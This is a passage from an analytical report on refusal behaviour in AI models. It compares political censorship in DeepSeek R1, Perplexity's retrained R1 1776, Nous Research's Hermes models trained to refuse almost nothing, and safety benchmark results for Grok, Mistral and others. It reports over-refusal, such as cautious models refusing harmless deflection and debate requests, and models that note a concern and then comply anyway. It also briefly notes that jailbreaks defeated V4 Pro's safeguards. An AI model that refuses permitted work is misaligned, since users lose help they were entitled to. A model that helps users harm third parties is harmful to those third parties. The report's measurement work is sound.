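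The political restrictions are also in the weights that people download. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) showed this in *R1dacted* by collecting about 10,030 English prompts that R1 would not answer properly. They kept only prompts that three other models (o3-mini-high, GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B) had not flagged as unsafe, because an earlier collection of prompts about sensitive Chinese topics contained many requests that were harmful in any country. Since o3-mini-high had refused about 83% of that earlier collection, a high refusal rate on it was weak evidence of Chinese censorship.

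R1 openly refused only 2.7% of the prompts in the new collection. To the other 97.3% it gave a stock answer praising China or its government's position. For example, when asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, R1 answered that Taiwan has always belonged to China. These answers count as refusals by evasion, but a search for apologies would miss them. Pan and Xu used such a search, so their 36% may be too low. Naseh and colleagues selected prompts that made R1 avoid the question, so their figures describe how it does this, not how often.

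In both kinds of response, R1 skipped its usual reasoning. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) describes the same pattern in a 70-billion-parameter version of R1. To test whether skipping the reasoning causes the refusals, the researchers forced the model to skip it on 100 harmless queries, and the model refused only three. The missing reasoning therefore seems to be mostly a sign of refusal rather than a cause.

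*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) reports on repeated tests of several models. DeepSeek's refusals were concentrated on sensitive Chinese topics in both English and Chinese. In English it most often refused prompts about free speech and liberalism in China, and in Chinese, prompts about the persecution of intellectuals and suffering under communist rule. GPT-5 refused 1.2% of all prompts.

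The restrictions can also affect questions about other countries. CEIAS, a research institute that studies Asia, asked Chinese models about human rights, opposition movements and minorities elsewhere in the world. In about a quarter of its answers on politically sensitive topics, DeepSeek switched to official Chinese messages.

American models also refuse some political requests. According to *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* (Osmonbekov, 2026), Meta's Oversight Board tested ten models from six companies, including DeepSeek. On average, the models refused 34% of requests to criticize governments that restrict speech and 14% of requests to criticize governments that mostly don't. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping but wrote all five about Donald Trump. Grok 4 Fast refused none of the political requests,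 whereas DeepSeek refuses many.

### What Perplexity's version changed

In February 2025 the US search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer political questions. Perplexity's experts identified about 300 topics that R1 might censor, according to eWeek. The company collected prompts about these topics and trained the model on more open answers. When asked how Taiwan's independence might affect Nvidia's share price, the original R1 restated China's claim to the island. R1 1776 gave a financial analysis and mentioned that China might retaliate with export bans or cyberattacks.

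*R1 1776*, Perplexity's description of the model, reports a test on more than 1,000 examples in several languages. Human annotators and judge models assessed how often the model evaded a question or gave an overly sanitised answer. Perplexity describes the model as fully "uncensored" and found that it matched the original R1 on mathematics and reasoning. This suggests that a company with enough computing power can remove R1's political refusals without making the model noticeably less capable.

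Perplexity ran these tests on its own product and didn't report whether the retraining changed how R1 1776 handles requests for help with crimes. The political prompts had harmless answers, so training the model to give them wouldn't necessarily have made it comply with more harmful requests, but it might have if the model learned to refuse less in general.

### Concerns that R1 raised and then dropped

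R1 usually displays its reasoning, so researchers can see whether that reasoning mentions a problem before R1 complies. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) gave R1 and five other models 100 requests for tactical help with something mildly questionable. Each request came in two versions, one of which included an instruction to leave values concerns out of the reasoning. The models then labelled one another's responses without being told which model had written them.

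R1 rejected the questionable framing on 57 of the 100 items without that instruction, but complied on all 100 with it. In 83 of those 100 cases, its reasoning still raised the concern about the framing, but R1 treated the instruction as a constraint of the task and set the concern aside without objecting. In the other 17, the reasoning didn't mention the concern.

| Model, told to leave values concerns out | Complied but objected | Refused | Total that resisted |
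|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17 | 8 | 25 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 16 | 21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

R1's compliance was therefore fairly typical, and even Claude followed the instruction three times out of four. The requests weren't explicitly harmful, so the result doesn't measure how often R1 complies with harmful requests, but it does show that R1 can recognise a problem and comply anyway. Mistral 7B similarly identified as unacceptable many prompts that it would probably have answered. In such cases, getting better at recognising harmful requests wouldn't make a model refuse more often unless the developer also changed how it responds to them.

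R1 was less compliant in another part of the study, in which users pressed the models to write something with an unkind or misleading slant. It declined and offered an alternative on 41% of items, compared with 91% for Claude, 23% for Gemini and 12% for Llama. Jalal-Kamali could examine only R1's reasoning, because the other models' responses didn't include theirs. Those models may have dropped similar concerns in their hidden reasoning.

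### V3.2, V4 and DeepSeek's written standards

DeepSeek has since released several newer models. Weidener and colleagues included V3.2 in their test on biology prompts, and the safety benchmark DeflectBench covers V4. V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model that the US government's CAISI had evaluated by April 2026. However, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* covers only the model's abilities and cost, so it doesn't update the agency's earlier findings on safety.

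In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) sent V4 Pro requests about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism through DeepSeek's official API. It refused every direct request, so it was not a low-refusal model on these subjects for users who simply asked. Jailbreaks defeated its safeguards almost every time, including by exploiting a weakness already known from V3.2. Copies run outside DeepSeek's service may behave differently. The test included no borderline prompts, so it gives no false refusal rate.

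The eleven standards DeepSeek published with the revised R1 paper still appear to be its clearest statement of what its service should refuse. Several resemble other companies' rules, such as those against helping with weapons, drugs, hacking or self-harm. DeepSeek's standards are based on the content of the response, whereas xAI's policy for Grok 4 was based on the user's intent. Under the standards, a disclaimer doesn't make a forbidden answer acceptable.

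Other standards go well beyond preventing harm. Responses shouldn't contain harsh criticism or mockery, glorify "counter-mainstream culture" or teach people how to get around network restrictions. They should also comply with "relevant local policies, laws, and regulations", which in China would include the rules on political content. Guo and colleagues allow developers to rewrite the standards for their own services, so a company outside China could drop these rules from its filter. It would still have to retrain R1 to remove the political refusals in the weights. None of the eleven standards includes an instruction to avoid blocking harmless answers.

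## Hermes 4: a model trained to refuse as little as possible

Unlike DeepSeek, which wrote its standards to prevent harmful answers, Nous Research treats refusal as the fault to correct, and it wrote a test that lowers a model's score for most refusals. When it launched Hermes 4 in August 2025, it advertised the models as "unencumbered by censorship". VentureBeat's *Nous Research drops Hermes 4 AI models that outperform ChatGPT* described them as designed to respond to nearly any request, but they still refused many of the prompts on Nous's own test.

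### A model that takes its values from the user

Developers usually align a model by training it to act on values they have chosen, but Nous calls its models "neutrally aligned", meaning that they take their values from the people who deploy and use them. *Hermes 3 Technical Report* (Teknium, Quesnelle and Guang, 2024) describes the previous version as trying to adopt whatever world view the system prompt sets out and then do what the user asks. In *Freedom at the Frontier*, its announcement of that version, Nous Research complained that leading models refuse simple questions and "hallucinate an authority's form of morality".

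Nous trained Hermes 3 mostly on AI-written responses to instructions. It removed refusals and badly formatted responses from the data, and the Hermes 3 report mentions no exception for harmful requests. The model learned by imitating the remaining responses, few or none of which were refusals.

Teknium, Jin and colleagues (2025) write in *Hermes 4 Technical Report* that they kept much of this data and added far more, for a total of about five million examples. Nous made many of the new examples with DataForge, a program that takes a passage from the web, turns it into another kind of text (an encyclopedia article might become a rap song), and writes an instruction based on the result. One model then answers the instruction, and a judge model grades the answer, usually for coherence, relevance, complexity, style and tone. For other tasks, Nous generated many solutions and kept those that passed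 an automatic check, such as whether every third word was in French.

Both methods select for doing what the instruction asks. The Hermes 4 report doesn't describe any examples meant to teach the model when to refuse, like those xAI used for Grok 4.1. Hermes 4's remaining refusals may come from the AI-written examples or from the models Nous started with. Nous built the two larger versions on Meta's Llama 3.1 and the smallest on Alibaba's Qwen3.

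The chat format also affects how Hermes behaves. A language model receives a conversation as one text, with labels that mark whose turn it is. The label for the model's turn is normally "assistant". When Nous changed it to "me" and added a suitable system prompt, Hermes 4 often spoke like a peer and made fewer disclaimers about being an AI. Nous also observed that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 frequently interrupted fictional scenes with such disclaimers, while Hermes 4 tended to stay in character. These observations come from sample conversations, and Nous did not report how often each behavior occurred.

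A model this easy to steer has no firm default behaviour. With an empty system prompt, the largest Hermes 3 model responded to "Who are you?" by playing a frightened person with amnesia. A business could presumably instruct Hermes to refuse whole subjects, but Nous didn't report how well this works. Being easy to steer could also make Hermes easier to misuse, as happened with Grok 4.20 when xAI trained it to follow system prompts more closely.

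### How the Nous refusal test works

Nous named its test RefusalBench. Weidener and colleagues later gave their biology benchmark the same name, so this report calls the earlier one the Nous refusal test. Teknium and colleagues listed 32 categories of request that leading models typically refuse, wrote 166 prompts by hand covering them, and used Claude Sonnet 4 to identify refusals. Each published score is an average of five runs.

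In 29 categories, a model gains by answering. In the other three, it gains by refusing: harm specific to minors, exploitation and human trafficking, and suicide and self-harm. If every prompt counts equally, the score is

Score = 100 × (prompts answered in the 29 categories + prompts refused in the other three) ÷ 166

The table combines results from the Hermes 4 report with results for a later release from Nous Research's model card, *Hermes 4.3 36B*. Hermes can write out its reasoning before it answers or respond directly, and Nous tested both modes.

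| Model | Score on the Nous refusal test |
|---|---|
| Hermes 4.3 36B, responding directly | 74.6 |
| Hermes 4.3 36B, reasoning | 72.3 |
| Hermes 4 14B, reasoning | 74.3 |
| Hermes 4 14B, responding directly | 39.9 |
| Hermes 4 405B, reasoning | 57.1 |
| Hermes 4 405B, responding directly | 43.2 |
| Grok 4 | 51.3 |
| DeepSeek V3-0324 | 28.1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 21.7 |
| GPT-4o | 17.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.0 |
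| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 16.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 15.4 |
| GPT-5 | 11.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 5.6 |

Nous built the largest Hermes 4 by training Llama 3.1 405B further, which raised the model's score from 21.7 to 57.1. Grok 4 was the only model from another developer to score above 50.

Reasoning raised the scores of all three sizes of Hermes 4 and nearly doubled the smallest model's score. A model can use reasoning to work out how to comply with a request. Nous's training may have encouraged this, because most of the training examples showed reasoning that ended in a completed task. Hermes 4.3, however, scored slightly higher without reasoning.

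Hermes 4.3 beat Nous's previous best score by only 0.3 points, since Nous had already reported 74.3 for the 14B version of Hermes 4. Nous nevertheless presents it as a large improvement on a previous best of 59.5, the score of the 70B version.

### What a high score can mean

The model card labels the scores as the percentage of questions answered, which can't be right for the three categories where refusals raise the score. Nous doesn't say how many prompts those categories contain. If it spread the 166 prompts evenly across all categories, these three contain about 16. A model that refused everything would then score about 10, and one that answered everything about 90.

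On the same assumption, Hermes 4 405B answered between 53% and 63% of the prompts in the other 29 categories when reasoning, so it refused more than a third of them. That is hard to reconcile with VentureBeat's description. Hermes 4.3 answered between 72% and 83% when responding directly. The ranges are wide because the reports don't break the scores down by category. These figures also don't show whether Hermes refuses requests about trafficking or harm to children, which Nous wanted it to refuse.

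The low score of gpt-oss-120b is odd, because refusing every prompt should have earned it more than 5.6 points. Either the three categories contain fewer than 16 prompts or the model answered some of them. Those answers weren't necessarily harmful. If a user mentioned suicide and the model responded with sympathy and a helpline number, the judge might reasonably not count this as a refusal, and the model would lose the point.

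More seriously, the score doesn't separate harmless requests from harmful ones. Suppose half of the roughly 150 prompts in the 29 categories are harmless and half are harmful. One model answers all the harmless prompts and refuses all the harmful ones, and another does the reverse. If both refuse everything in the other three categories, each scores about 55. On those 150 prompts, the first model has a Youden's J of 1 and the second a J of −1. A model that refused each prompt with 50% probability would average 50, well above every Claude and GPT model in the table.

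Nous chose the test's categories based on what leading models refuse, which includes both harmless requests and requests for help with serious crimes. The test therefore probably contains some of each. OR-Bench separates the two kinds, but Nous combined everything into one score.

Many of Nous's prompts in the 29 categories may lack clear criminal intent. Grok 4 answered roughly half of them, yet xAI reported that it answered fewer than 0.5% of direct requests with such intent. But Nous may have tested Grok without the system prompt that contained xAI's refusal policy. If so, Grok could have answered some prompts that xAI wanted it to refuse.

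DeepSeek's R1 scored slightly below Claude Sonnet 4 on Nous's test, even though R1 without its filter had refused very few of DeepSeek's own risky questions. The updated version that Nous tested may refuse more, but the prompts also differ. Most of DeepSeek's questions had a safe answer that R1 could give, while Nous looked for requests that models turn down.

A high score on the Nous test also doesn't measure how much harm a model's answers could do. The judge only identifies refusals, so a model that responds to a harmful request with safety advice may get the same credit as one that gives full instructions.

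Nous ran all of these tests itself, and its reports on Hermes 3 and Hermes 4 include no results from XSTest, OR-Bench or HarmBench. The reports give neither a false refusal rate nor a harmful compliance rate, so readers can't use Nous's figures to place Hermes on the trade-off frontier. Nous has made independent checks fairly easy, though. It released the models' weights and announced in *Introducing Hermes 4.3* that it was publishing the full set of test responses and scores. Other researchers could sort the prompts into harmless and harmful ones, then count false refusals and harmful answers separately.

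### The case for user control

Nous mainly argues that a model which only produces text can do very little by itself. People give it the power to act when they build it into a system, so Teknium and colleagues argued in the Hermes 3 report that safeguards are better placed in the system. They wrote that "for Hermes, there is no such thing as latent thoughtcrime," and worried that safeguards in the model would rule out whole lines of thought in advance.

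VentureBeat quoted a more practical argument from Tommy Shaughnessy, an investor in Nous, who called overcautious models "annoying as hell" and saw no point in an open model that refuses every request. The strength of his argument depends on how many refusals are false, which the Nous test doesn't measure.

Nous Research's *Introducing Arete-27B* (2026) gives another reason for wanting models that don't all follow the same rules. Nous argues that the leading developers have very similar views, so AI agents built on their models could all fail in the same way. Open weights let other companies change a model's outlook. Perplexity had done this with R1, and in November 2026 Nous did much the same with Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, which had refused or deflected some politically sensitive questions.

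Nous tested the result, Arete-27B, on 803 questions about subjects such as free expression, surveillance and democracy. With reasoning off, the share of answers that adopted the Chinese state's account fell from 22% to 0.9%. The average score for stating the relevant facts rose from 2.3 to 3.0 out of 5. However, Nous trained Arete to "reinforce Western values" that Nous itself chose. Arete gives users a wider choice of models, but it doesn't have the neutral alignment that Nous promised with Hermes.

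### Harm to people who aren't the user

User control makes most sense when the user bears the risk. An adult who asks about the dangers of a recreational drug can decide what to do with the answer. But someone who asks for help defrauding a pensioner can't consent on the pensioner's behalf. A model that is neutral about its user's aims therefore favours the user over anyone the user wants to harm.

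Nous seems to accept part of this objection. Two of the three categories in which it rewards refusals, harm to minors and human trafficking, mainly involve victims other than the user. The Hermes 4 report doesn't explain why it leaves out other crimes with victims, such as fraud or poisoning. If Nous accepts that a model should sometimes refuse a request in order to protect other people, it needs a reason to exclude those crimes.

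Nous replies that the surrounding system should provide the protection, and this can work well for agents. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, includes one called Hermes, which appears to be Nous's own. When this agent runs on a user's computer, its software blocks twelve patterns of destructive command, including ones that erase a disk, even if the user has turned off approval requests. The software also looks for 47 other patterns of dangerous command, and users can have a second language model approve or deny commands. So if the agent is Nous's, the company doesn't leave every decision to the user.

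These safeguards work because a command has to pass through the software before it can do any damage. They don't stop the model from writing an answer that explains how to poison someone. Whoever runs the system could choose to screen the text as well, as DeepSeek's service does. Nous promotes Hermes 4.3 as a private model that people can run on ordinary graphics cards, and those users decide whether to install a filter.

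The danger Hermes adds depends on what its users could have done without it. Meta had already published the weights of Llama 3.1, so Hermes makes the most difference to people who lacked the skill to retrain that model themselves. People with that skill gained little from Hermes.

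## The families compared on the same general safety tests

Nous Research tested Hermes mainly on prompts it had written itself, and xAI and DeepSeek did much the same with their models, so their results are hard to compare. Stanford's HELM Safety leaderboard uses the same prompts to test models from many developers. In *HELM Safety*, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues explain that a common test was needed because of gaps in the published results. When they launched the leaderboard in November 2024, DeepSeek's 67-billion-parameter chat model had no published results on any of the five tests they chose, and Mistral 7B had results on three, but only for an older version.

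Two of the five tests are HarmBench and XSTest. The other three are:

- SimpleSafetyTests, 100 blunt requests that almost anyone would call harmful.
- AnthropicRedTeam, nearly 39,000 attempts to provoke a model into a harmful response.
- BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about social bias.

Two judge models grade the responses to every test except BBQ. Scores run from 0 to 1, and a higher score means safer behavior. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, collected these scores on November 3, 2025.

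| Model | HarmBench | XSTest | SimpleSafetyTests | AnthropicRedTeam | BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 0.40 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.65 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.66 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

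GPT-5 and Grok 4 tied on XSTest, but GPT-5 scored 0.98 on HarmBench and Grok 4 scored only 0.40. GPT-5 appears to have given far fewer harmful answers without refusing more harmless prompts, but this conclusion depends on what HELM's XSTest score measures.

### What a tie on XSTest means

For HELM's XSTest score, Kaiyom and colleagues combine results from all 450 prompts, giving credit for helpful answers to the safe prompts and harmless responses to the unsafe ones, so the score isn't a false refusal rate. A model would score about 0.56 if it answered everything and about 0.44 if it refused everything.

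A model that scored 0.97 on XSTest lost the credit for about 14 prompts, or at most 16 allowing for rounding. If it lost all of that credit by refusing safe prompts, its false refusal rate was about 6%. So if the judges give no credit for a false refusal, the false refusal rates of GPT-5 and Grok 4 can't differ by more than about six percentage points. Their HarmBench scores differ by 58 points.

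The same arithmetic shows that Grok 4 gave harmful answers to at most about 8% of XSTest's 200 unsafe prompts, so it did not answer everything. In 2023, Mistral 7B without its safety prompt fully complied with 64% of these prompts, and would have scored about 0.71 under HELM's scheme.

However, XSTest (Röttger et al.) is too easy to establish that GPT-5's caution causes no extra false refusals. Stanford's AIMS Lab marks HELM's version of the test as saturated, which means that the best models have little room left to improve. OR-Bench's hard prompts still separated models by tens of percentage points when most of them already did well on XSTest. GPT-5 could therefore refuse many more prompts of that kind than Grok 4 without the difference showing up in their XSTest scores.

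### Why Grok 4 did well on xAI's test and badly on HarmBench

xAI reported that Grok 4 answered fewer than 0.5% of direct harmful requests. HELM also sends its requests directly, yet Grok 4 lost 60% of the available credit on HarmBench. Several differences between the tests could explain this.

The most obvious difference is in the prompts. xAI's queries all showed clear criminal intent. HarmBench also covers harassment, misinformation and copyright, and many of its prompts name what the user wants without giving a reason. Grok 4's good results on SimpleSafetyTests and XSTest's unsafe prompts fit this explanation, since those requests are blunt.

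Copyright prompts alone can't account for the result, as was also the case in DeepSeek's own test of R1. In a later release, HELM's version of HarmBench had 400 prompts, the same number as HarmBench's full set of text behaviours, a quarter of which concern copyright. If the November scores used the same prompts and Grok 4 failed every copyright item, it still failed about 47% of the others. On the same assumptions, DeepSeek-R1 would have failed about 37% of them.

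The system prompt may matter even more. xAI had put Grok 4's refusal policy there, but HELM runs some tests with no system prompt, according to AIMS Lab's *SimpleSafetyTests*. If HELM ran HarmBench that way too, and xAI's service added nothing of its own, it tested Grok 4 without the policy.

Input filters are a less likely explanation. xAI's filters screened for only a few subjects, and most of HarmBench covers other subjects. Even if the filters checked HELM's requests, Grok 4 would have had to handle the requests on those other subjects by itself.

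The judges probably don't explain the gap either. xAI's judge model looked for refusals, while HELM's judges look for harm, so a harmless answer to a harmful prompt would count against Grok 4 in xAI's test but in its favour on HELM. That should have made HELM the more lenient of the two. Judging still adds some noise. In DeepSeek's own HarmBench run, R1 scored 35% without its filter, 12 points below its HELM score.

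### Newer models, with Mistral included

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives HELM scores from May 31, 2026 for a newer set of models, including Mistral Large 3. It also gives results from AIR-Bench, another benchmark on Stanford's site. AIR-Bench has 5,694 prompts in 314 risk categories drawn from government regulations and company policies. Its score is the share of requests that a model appropriately refused.

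| Model | HarmBench | XSTest | SimpleSafetyTests | AnthropicRedTeam | AIR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.78 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.47 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
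| Qwen3.6 Max | 0.99 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.86 |

Grok changed the most. Its HarmBench score rose from 0.40 to 0.91 in about seven months, while its XSTest score fell by only 0.01. By then xAI was training its refusal policy into the model, so testing without a system prompt no longer removed the policy. The new scores are what we would expect if the missing system prompt had caused much of Grok 4's failure, though the training also covered more kinds of request.

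Grok 4.3 still had the lowest score in the table on AnthropicRedTeam, seven points below Grok 4. A model can evidently learn to refuse the plain requests in HarmBench but remain easier than the other models to provoke into giving harmful answers.

Mistral Large 3 is the clearest low-refusal model of the group. It refused 40% of AIR-Bench's requests overall, and only 21% of those about cybersecurity and the misuse of computer systems. Grok 4.3 refused 78% in that domain and Claude Opus 4.7 refused 75%. These results give some outside support to SpaceXAI's claim that Grok refuses more risky security requests than Claude, although the gap is far smaller than on the company's own test and the model versions differ.

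Mistral, Claude and GPT-5.5 all score 0.94 on XSTest, but the same combined score can result from different mixes of false refusals and harmful answers. If Mistral lost all its points by answering unsafe prompts and Claude lost all its points by refusing safe ones, Claude would have refused about 11% of the safe prompts and Mistral none. Qwen is a better comparison because its score of 0.97 leaves less room for such differences. It can have refused at most about 6% of the safe prompts, and it also scored 0.99 on HarmBench, more than twice Mistral's score. Mistral's permissiveness therefore gave it, at most, slightly fewer false refusals than Qwen on XSTest.

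HELM's overall averages make Mistral and DeepSeek look worse than these tests do. Mistral averaged 0.67 and DeepSeek 0.80, but both figures include BBQ, on which Mistral scored 0.14 and DeepSeek 0.49. Mistral's BBQ score is below the 0.33 or so that a model would get by guessing at random among the three options. HELM accepts only an exact match with the right answer, so Mistral may have put its answers in the wrong format. Gemini scored 0.00 on BBQ, but its average of 0.87 excludes that test. Without BBQ, Mistral's average would be about 0.81 and DeepSeek's about 0.89.

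The three families compare differently on other tests in the same index. The Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, measures how often models answer hazardous expert questions about virology. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Mistral Large 3 answered all of them, GPT-5.5 answered 84%, Grok 4.3 answered 44% and Claude Opus 4.7 answered 42%. But on the center's test of agents under attack, where a lower score is better, Grok, DeepSeek and Mistral all scored between 90 and 91, about twice the scores of Claude (44.5) and GPT-5.5 (41.5). Grok 4.20 had shown a similar weakness in xAI's own tests of agents.

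In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave failing grades to three companies, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. But the grades cover far more than refusals. Their 37 indicators range from whistleblowing policies to military use.

### Misleading arguments on request

The largest gap between cautious and low-refusal models appears on a test of a much milder kind of harm. *DeflectBench* (Kanke, 2026) asked four models to deflect a claim instead of answering it, using whataboutism (pointing to some other wrong), ad hominem (attacking the speaker) or red herrings (changing the subject). For example, a model might respond to the claim that Argentina won the 2022 World Cup by asking about controversies at the 2018 tournament, which France won.

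Kanke combined 80 claims with 15 prompts and sent each combination to each model five times, without a system prompt. Some prompts were plain requests and others added a reason. The table shows how often the models refused under four of the seven framings and across all 15 prompts.

| Framing | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model is a debate coach writing examples for students | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
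| Plain request | 37.6% | 32.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| The user is running a political campaign | 85.2% | 100.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| The user states an intent to manipulate | 66.2% | 99.9% | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| All prompts | 47.3% | 52.8% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

DeepSeek and Grok almost never refused, but complying was often the right response. People study these techniques to recognise them, and a bad argument about a football result is harmless. Claude and GPT-5.5 refused a third of the plain requests, and most of these were probably false refusals. Both models refused the ad hominem prompts particularly often, possibly because these asked for an attack on a named person, a fictional man called Jordan Ivanov.

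The case for refusing is stronger when a user says they want to manipulate people. Even then, the request is legal and the model's help adds little, since most adults already know how to change the subject. Requests from political campaigns are harder to judge, because a campaign could use a model to produce misleading replies in bulk but also has ordinary reasons to ask for drafts. GPT-5.5 refused every campaign request that named a technique.

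If one nevertheless counts the prompts that state an intent to manipulate as harmful and the plain requests as harmless, Youden's J is 0.67 for GPT-5.5, 0.29 for Claude, 0.01 for DeepSeek and 0.00 for Grok. On this subject, the two low-refusal models refused at almost the same rate whether or not the user stated an intent to manipulate. For Grok, this is consistent with xAI's policy, since misleading rhetoric is usually legal.

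The cautious models' refusals gave little protection, because anyone could get the same material by asking for a debate coach's examples. All four models named the fallacy in 89% to 99% of these responses, but a dishonest user could easily delete the label.

The refusals also depended little on the claims themselves. Across the 80 claims, the average refusal rate varied only between 19% and 30%, while changing the framing could move GPT-5.5's rate from 0% to 100%. Claude refused to deflect from true claims (54%) more often than from contested ones (39%), which makes some sense for a model meant to be honest. GPT-5.5's refusals could depend on superficial wording, as it refused only 2% of the time when a prompt asked for a deflection without naming a technique or a political purpose, compared with 67.5% for Claude.

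Refusal rates also don't show how the models complied. Kanke counted a response as clean if it neither named the fallacy nor undercut it with disclaimers. DeepSeek's responses were clean in 80% of all cases and Grok's in 69%, compared with 14% for GPT-5.5 and 0.3% for Claude. Claude complied about half the time, but almost always in a way that would warn a reader. Two judge models assigned these finer labels, and no human checked them.

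DeflectBench is therefore weak evidence that Grok and DeepSeek are dangerous, and a refusal rate near zero can be very misleading out of context. The same model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, refused every direct request when Struppek and colleagues tested it on far more serious harms.

### Which harmful requests Grok answers

A test with many kinds of harmful request gives a better idea of which requests a model will refuse. Li and colleagues sent 200 prompts in 14 categories to 16 models. They took 132 from an existing benchmark and the other 68 from logs of real conversations with chatbots. The main comparison includes Grok 4.20 but no model from DeepSeek or Mistral.

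Grok complied fully or partly with 40 of the 200 prompts (20%), almost exactly the average for the 16 models. Claude Opus 4.6 complied with 11.5% and GPT-5.3 with 12%, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 complied with 17%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is not marketed as rebellious, complied with 34.5%.

Grok refused 141 prompts, and xAI's service blocked another 19 before the model could respond. Without those blocks, Grok might have answered none, some or all of the 19, so its compliance rate could have been between 20% and 29.5%. Even at 29.5%, Grok would have complied less often than Gemini did with its own blocks in place.

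The categories differ much more than the totals. The table gives the share of prompts that each model refused, leaving out blocked prompts and the few that the judge failed to classify.

| Category | Grok 4.20 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 92% | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| Non-violent crimes | 90% | 90% | 90% | 70% |
| Misuse of code | 100% | 90% | 80% | 50% |
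| Indiscriminate weapons | 86% | 50% | 89% | 75% |
| Child sexual exploitation | 62% | 88% | 88% | 46% |
| Hate | 70% | 83% | 87% | 65% |
| Sexual content | 68% | 88% | 84% | 50% |
| Elections | 70% | 90% | 100% | 50% |
| Intellectual property | 70% | 100% | 100% | 56% |
| Specialised advice | 40% | 60% | 50% | 40% |

Grok refused about as often as Claude and GPT-5.3 on non-violent crime and the misuse of code, but noticeably less often on hate, sexual content, elections and intellectual property. This is roughly consistent with xAI's policy, which concentrates on crime, because much of the material in the other categories is legal. It also fits Microsoft's finding that Grok was more likely than other models to produce hateful and sexual content.

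Child sexual exploitation doesn't fit the pattern, since xAI's policy explicitly forbids help with it. xAI also has an input filter for such material, and the table omits the requests it caught. If the filter stopped the most blatant requests, the ones that reached Grok were more ambiguous, and the 62% refusal rate understates how often users would have received no help. A classifier also sorted the prompts into categories, so some may belong elsewhere. Even with these caveats, a low refusal rate in this category is not reassuring.

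Most categories contain only 10 to 25 prompts, so a single response can change a figure by several percentage points. Grok's 86% on weapons corresponds to six refusals out of seven. Claude's surprising 50% in the same category is also based on at most ten prompts.

Some of the compliance may also have been correct. The 16 models together refused only 47% of the requests for specialised advice, which covers subjects such as medicine, law and money. A person who can't afford a lawyer may be better off with a careful answer than with none. Li and colleagues sent no harmless prompts, so their results can't show whether the models that refused more were also better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

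Grok's refusals were much like those of its competitors. It gave an ethical reason in 77% of them. It described the request or the user's aim as wrong in 78%, compared with 61% for GPT-5.3 and 82% for Claude Opus 4.6. Grok users would have received fewer moral lectures only because Grok refused less often.

### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, launched an index on December 1, 2026 that combines false refusals and harmful answers into one score. The company's *Toward a safer future* (2026) lists five tests. Four are adapted from public tests: FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench. The company wrote the fifth to check whether a model still refuses when faced with common adversarial techniques. The index therefore includes the harder borderline prompts that HELM lacks.

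For each model, the company combines the refusal rate on harmful requests with the compliance rate on harmless requests about the same types of harm. It gives the refusal rate more weight because of the severity of the harms. If the combination is an ordinary weighted average, the formula is

Score = w × refusal rate on harmful requests + (1 − w) × compliance rate on harmless requests

where w is greater than one half. With equal weights, and if every response is either a refusal or an answer, the score would be (1 + J) ÷ 2 and would rank models exactly as Youden's J does.

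The choice of w determines how much over-refusal lowers a model's score. Suppose one model refuses 98% of harmful requests and 40% of harmless ones, while another refuses 95% and 5%. If w, the weight on refusals, is two thirds, the first scores 0.85 and the second 0.95. The first would score higher only if w were above about 0.92. A weight of two thirds would also favour refusing everything, which would score 0.67, over answering everything, which would score 0.33. A different kind of mean could penalise both much more heavily.

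Artificial Analysis limits the first version of its index to harms that almost everyone condemns, such as offensive hacking, child abuse and weapons of mass destruction. It leaves out manipulation, bias and ideological preference, where the correct response is a matter of judgement. This avoids disputes like the one over DeflectBench's prompts, but it also excludes many of the subjects on which Grok differs most from cautious models. Non-consensual sexual imagery will be added only in a later version. A low-refusal model could do well on the index and still deserve its reputation on the subjects left out. Nous Research was one of the partners that supported the launch, although it objects to most refusals in its own models.

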